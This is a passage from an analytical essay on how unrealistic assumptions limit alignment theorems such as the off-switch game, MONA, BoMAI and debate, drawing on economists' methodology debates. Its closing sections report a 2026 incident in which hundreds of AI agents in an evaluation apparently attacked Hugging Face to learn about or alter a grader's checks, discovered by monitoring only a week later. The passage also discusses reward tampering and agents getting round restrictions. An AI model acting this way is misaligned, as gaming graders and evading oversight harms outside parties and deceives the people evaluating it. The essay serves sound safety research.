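| Low-stakes retraining | No single decision does lasting harm | Average regret falls towards zero | The bound rises with the cost of the worst decision | Gradual, until the bound is useless |
| Prover-estimator debate | Honest arguments are stable and the judge is reliable | The system answers most questions correctly | An honest debater's guaranteed reward falls as arguments become more fragile | Gradual but steep |
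| Repeated pricing | The buyer is myopic | The seller's regret grows only as log log T | The least possible regret rises with the buyer's patience | Gradual |
| Multitask pay | The agent is indifferent between tasks | Any bonus for the measured task makes the work worthless | A small bonus does little harm | Gradual |
| Incomplete proxy | The robot optimises completely | Every omitted attribute falls to its minimum | A robot that stops early may do some good | Gradual in the recommendation example |

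### Why some losses are gradual

An agent that always picks its best option switches from one option to another all at once, even if its incentives change smoothly. In the off-switch example, the value of deferring falls steadily as the human's error rate rises, but the robot keeps deferring until the rate reaches 40% and then stops. An observer could see this coming by measuring the robot's shrinking incentive to defer, but not by watching its behaviour alone.

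Most of the gradual losses also depend on a limit to how much can go wrong. A round of the pricing game is never worth more than 1 to the buyer, and the multitask agent has only 10 hours to misallocate. The two-action example has no such limit, so only γ = 0 is safe there. Several theorems that seem to be about patience or influence therefore also rely on bounded stakes, an assumption Christiano makes explicit.

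### What each assumption is about

The assumptions concern different things, so researchers have to check them in different ways. They can test volunteers to measure how often people misjudge an action. They can read the training code to see whether it sets γ = 0, although Krueger and colleagues showed that this setting does not determine how the learner will behave. Security engineers can examine what the system can reach, which mostly determines whether a decision could do lasting harm. An assumption about the agent's goals is the hardest to check, because many goals can produce the same behaviour.

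Two assumptions can also be hard to satisfy together. The off-switch game needs a human who is less likely than the robot to misjudge the action, but debate is meant for questions that the human cannot answer alone. A designer who wanted both guarantees for the same decision would have to show that debate improves the human's judgement enough to meet the off-switch game's assumption.

It also matters whether an idealisation makes the result look better or worse than it would be in reality. The sealed room makes safety look easier to achieve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an optimiser that runs to completion, which makes a flawed objective look more harmful than it would be if the system stopped early. A favourable assumption can strengthen a negative result. Garber and colleagues assumed that the human was rational and shared the assistant's goal, and still found cases where always deferring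 was not the best policy. Real people make mistakes, which can give an assistant further reasons not to defer.

The sealed room, MONA's approval rule and the oracle's hidden answers are specifications, so a developer could make them true, though doing so would have drawbacks. The other assumptions mostly describe people or systems as they are. If buyers are patient, for example, a seller cannot make them impatient and needs a theorem about patient buyers instead.

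### The economists' debate

Economists have argued about idealised models since the nineteenth century. The best-known contribution is Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), in which he held that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. According to Aydinonat's *Philosophy of Economics Rules* (2018), most economists took this to mean that assumptions do not matter as long as the model works, though Friedman's argument was more nuanced.

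By Friedman's test, a seller may treat buyers as myopic if this predicts their purchases, whatever they are really thinking. That is reasonable for a seller who constantly gets new data, but it is much riskier to treat an AI system this way when it will face situations unlike its tests. In the two-action example, an agent with γ = 0 and one with γ = 0.4 both choose honesty, so assuming myopia predicts both choices perfectly. But if the reward for tampering rises from 3 to 101, the agent with γ = 0.4 tampers.

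Friedman recognised that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many hypotheses, and suggested choosing between them partly by simplicity. Simplicity does not settle whether an agent is myopic, because the simplest goal that fits its behaviour may not be its actual goal.

In *Economic Models*, Gibbard and Varian (1978) asked how models with unrealistic assumptions could help us understand the world. As Aydinonat summarises their answer, a model is a caricature that isolates some part of reality and depicts a tendency. How far to trust it depends on whether its results hold when the assumptions change.

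The multitask agent who abandons half his work for a penny an hour is a caricature in this sense. Few real workers would do that, but the exaggeration makes it easy to see that paying for one task draws effort away from another. If the agent has some reason of his own to divide his time evenly, the payment still shifts his effort, but by less. The off-switch result is less robust, because enough human error reverses it.

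Gibbard and Varian also thought that economists often use models to answer "what if" questions. *An Assessment of the Scientific Standing of Economics* quotes their observation that much economic theorising consists of investigating models rather than forming and testing explicit hypotheses. Researchers have studied the off-switch game in the same way, asking in turn what happens if the human makes mistakes, if the robot misunderstands the human and if each has private information.

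### Isolation and credibility

The philosopher Uskali Mäki calls many idealisations "strategic falsehoods". In *MISSing the World* (2009), he gives the example of an astronomer who studies the pull between the sun and one planet by assuming that the other planets exert no gravity. The assumption is false, but it isolates the mechanism the astronomer wants to understand. The assumption of a perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox similarly rules out bad supervision as a cause of failure.

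Mäki compares this kind of isolation to a laboratory experiment, in which the experimenter physically removes the disturbances that a theorist would assume are absent. BoMAI's design does both, since the sealed room would physically exclude the influences that the proof excludes by assumption. Without such a barrier, disturbances can return, as one did when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training.

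In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden argues that models are imaginary worlds that theorists construct, not simplified versions of the real world. Only inductive inference can connect a model to the real world, and the inference is stronger when the imaginary world is a believable account of what could have been true.

One of his examples is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which sellers know the quality of each car and buyers know only the average. At any price p, owners offer only cars that are worth p or less to them, so the average car offered is worth p/2 to its owner. Buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, so the average car offered is worth only 0.75p to them. They refuse to pay p, whatever p is, so no cars are sold. Real used cars sell, but the model is persuasive because it is easy to believe that sellers know more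 than buyers.

The example of the forecaster that causes a bank run is credible in the same way. Readers don't have to believe the exact formula that connects the forecast to the run, because they know that depositors react to rumours. BoMAI is harder to judge by this standard. Readers have no experience of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis, so their sense of what is plausible is a poor guide to how it would behave. This is a general difficulty for alignment theorists, who lack the lifetime's familiarity with their subject that economists have with people.

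Some theorems make no claim that depends on whether their assumptions are credible. *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (Sugden, 2023) discusses models used to study formal relationships between concepts without drawing conclusions about the world. Oesterheld and colleagues' proof that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards a misreport in some situation is a result of this kind. It holds however real forecasters behave. We need evidence only to claim that a particular forecaster is in such a situation.

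### Checking the critical assumptions

Rodrik advises checking the assumptions whose failure would change the conclusion. He writes that a model's empirical relevance depends on "the realism of its critical assumptions", in a passage that Rubinstein (2017) quotes with approval in *Comments on Economic Models, Economics, and Economists*. Rubinstein likewise thinks that economists should test a model's assumptions and not its predictions, the opposite of Friedman's view. He compares a model to a story, where a reader asks whether the basic situation is plausible and does not expect the ending to come true.

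The MONA experiments show how to identify critical assumptions. In those small environments, the result held when the approval scores contained random errors but failed when approval depended on a later decision. Without such tests, nobody can tell a harmless simplification from a critical assumption. Aydinonat similarly argues that Rodrik's idea of a critical assumption needs a closer study of how robust results are.

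Rodrik also warns against treating one model as the only model of a subject. A seller who applied the myopic-buyer model to returning customers would make this mistake, even though the model itself is sound.

Rubinstein is more sceptical about what any model can do. He says that in forty years no model has persuaded him that economic theory might have direct practical use, and he values models for clarifying ideas. BoMAI would easily meet that standard, because it explains why an agent might have no use for power. Cohen and colleagues also hope that engineers will build systems with some of its features. A model meant as a blueprint needs much stronger evidence for its assumptions than one meant to illustrate an idea.

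*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) defines a "chameleon" as a model whose assumptions have doubtful connections to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it without enough criticism. The claim that a robot unsure of people's preferences will let them switch it off would become a chameleon in a policy document that omitted the assumption that the human is rational. So would the claim that an incomplete objective leads to disaster, if the document omitted the assumption of a complete optimiser.

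Pfleiderer partly blames the idea that models deserve equal standing until someone has tested them definitively. This idea is especially tempting in alignment, where a definitive test may be impossible or too dangerous. For example, nobody has refuted BoMAI's memory assumption, but that adds very little to the weak evidence for it.

### Where the comparison with economics weakens

Economists can often compare a model with data about existing people and markets. Friedman thought experience provided abundant evidence, such as the many times prices rose after a large increase in the quantity of money. He also admitted that such evidence is indirect and hard to interpret, so failed hypotheses are "seldom downed for good". Economics, too, often lacks quick and decisive tests.

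Alignment theorists are in a worse position when they reason about systems that nobody has built. They can test smaller systems, as Krueger and colleagues did, but must then argue that the results carry over to more capable ones. They also cannot wait for repeated experience of the worst outcomes.

The one advantage of idealised assumptions in alignment theory is that developers design the systems and can make some of the assumptions true, for example by limiting the length of an episode or cutting off a network connection. This advantage is smallest for assumptions about a trained system's goals, which developers do not set directly.

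### What an informative model of AI risk would need

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, doubt that formal models can settle whether virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They ask what a model would have to contain to help evaluate a standard argument for this hypothesis, and take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

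They explain the method with an example. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can be quite inaccurate and still help settle this argument, but it has to include the Moon's motion and the rocket's travel time. Including them isn't sufficient, because the model might still leave out something important, such as the Moon's diameter.

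Each step of the argument about extinction leads to a condition in the same way.

| Step in the argument | What the model must include |
|---|---|
| People cannot fully specify what they value | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" are not basic, labelled parts of the model |
| A flawed goal gives the agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The agent can change or dismantle almost anything |
| Extreme disruption would cause extinction | Some outcomes represent human extinction |
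| A powerful agent can get round restrictions | At least one of: other agents that react flexibly, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or effects the designer did not know about |

The modeller must also have tried to represent reality with some accuracy. Kovarik and colleagues note that the rules of chess model the game well, but not a war between two medieval kingdoms. For a rigorous argument, experts must also be able to find the agent's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except this one, and each condition seems to make a model harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, because the informative models may be too complex to analyse and experiments might require building dangerous systems.

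None of the models in the earlier sections meets all these conditions. The two-action example fails the first, because one of its actions is labelled as tampering. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also fails it, because it treats the things people value as basic quantities. Camera Dropbox satisfies part of the last condition, because the camera is inside the environment and the agent can block it, but nothing in its four-by-four grid represents extinction.

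This is not a defect in those models, because they were built to study narrower questions. A grid with two boxes can show whether a shorter horizon discourages a two-step hack. Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the large question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. But the parts may not be independent, because one stage of development can weaken a guarantee about another. For example, selection among finished systems might weaken MONA's guarantee.

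### In defence of imperfect theorems

A theorem with doubtful assumptions can still be useful evidence. If it shows that a system is safe whenever assumption X is true, the system is at least as likely to be safe as X is to be true. The theorem helps when people can judge X more reliably than safety directly.

Suppose a proof that a system is safe has four independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is about 66%. If the system would be safe half the time when at least one assumption is false, its overall chance of being safe is about 83%. That could be a large improvement on having no proof, but it is far from the certainty that the word "proof" suggests.

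An assumption can also be false in a way that hardly matters. For example, a proof that people could always correct a certain program in a world that obeyed Newtonian physics would be good evidence about the real world, unless the proof depended on some way in which Newtonian physics differs from real physics.

The more serious danger comes from assumptions nobody thought to list. For example, a proof about training might treat every update to a network as infinitely small. Real updates are larger, and where two paths diverge, they could send the network down a different one from the proof's. The natural precaution is to test a simple theorem on real systems, ideally while mistakes still do little harm, before building more ambitious theorems on it.

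### A model tested against an incident

Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, compares a formal model with the record of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A mean field game has many interchangeable players, each of whom responds to the others' combined behaviour rather than to any one player. In this model, the players are AI agents deciding whether to join the attack. They suspect that an automatic grader will check how they obtained their answers, and they hope to alter the evidence.

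In the model, an agent has a reason to attack only when

π × R > (1 − π) × η

where π is the probability it gives to the grader making this check, R measures how easily attackers could alter the record, and η is the perceived risk of being caught. No agent attacks unless π exceeds η/(η + R). If nobody can alter the record, R is zero and no agent attacks at any π below 1, provided that attacking carries some risk. In one version that fits the data well, η is 0.001 and R starts at 0.0001, so an agent has to be about 91% sure of the check before it attacks. Six discoveries by the agents each double R, and the threshold falls to about 14%.

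Graber is unusually open about what the model fails to explain. He tested successive versions against six features of the record, including how many agents attacked, when most of them joined and how much running time they had left. The three best versions each match five. His first version fitted the growth in participation less well than a simple S-shaped curve did. The model covers the roughly 700 agents that responded to the discoveries, but not the dozen or so that made them. The version that accounts for participation works best when its agents do not interact at all, so Graber says it is not a game.

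Graber also lists what he assumed without deriving it and, where possible, gives the size of the error. For example, the model treats the decision to attack as irreversible, but 28 of the 684 attackers stopped attacking before their runs ended. The list also includes the assumption that agents do not discount the future, which Graber uses to prove that no agent attacks if every agent is certain that the grader makes no check. He points out that the theorem holds with any amount of discounting as long as every agent receives its score at the end of its run, so the critical assumption is about when agents receive their scores, not whether they discount the future.

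Another variant tests a form of myopia in which agents respond to past discoveries but never expect another. At the coarser time resolution, it fits the overall growth in participation as well as the best forward-looking variant, whose agents do expect more discoveries. But it never reproduces the early plateau, the total number of attackers and the time of the main surge together, while the forward-looking variants do so at ten of the settings tested. Myopia can therefore be harmless or critical within the same model, depending on what the model is used for.

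The fit is still weak evidence for the model's practical advice. Graber built the later versions after seeing where the earlier ones failed, and he took the times of the six discoveries from the record. His recommendation to keep records where agents cannot alter them is based on the theorem, which no experiment has tested on a population of agents.

### Myopia and the systems of 2026

The same incident suggests that strict myopia describes current systems poorly. Graber reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of runs in that evaluation and that many lasted for days. An agent with γ = 0 at every step would have no reason to work for days towards a score that arrives at the end.

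The agents could still have been myopic in the looser sense of caring only about their own run. Independent reviewers looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. This is consistent with the agents caring about their own scores, but it doesn't show whether they also cared about anything after the run. Even if they cared only about their own run, this didn't prevent the attack, because runs were long enough for an attack to seem worthwhile before they ended. Cohen and colleagues put their myopic agent in a sealed room for the same reason.

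MONA is also harder to apply to long runs. If a developer treats a three-day run as one step, that step can contain an entire hack. If the developer divides the run into one-hour steps, 10,000 such runs need 720,000 approval scores. People could not give each score much thought, so AI systems would probably have to do most of the scoring, and the developer would need a reason to trust them.

The low-stakes assumption did not hold in this evaluation either. The agents harmed an outside company, and Graber notes that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a week after activity on the agents' message board had wound down. Retraining cannot correct a mistake that nobody has noticed. By contrast, Buhl and colleagues' debate safety case relies on short runs in an isolated datacentre.

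A single evaluation shows how far current use has moved from the two-step tasks in MONA's language-model experiments, but it does not show how developers train their systems. It also does not refute myopia as a specification, since a developer could still choose to train on short steps.
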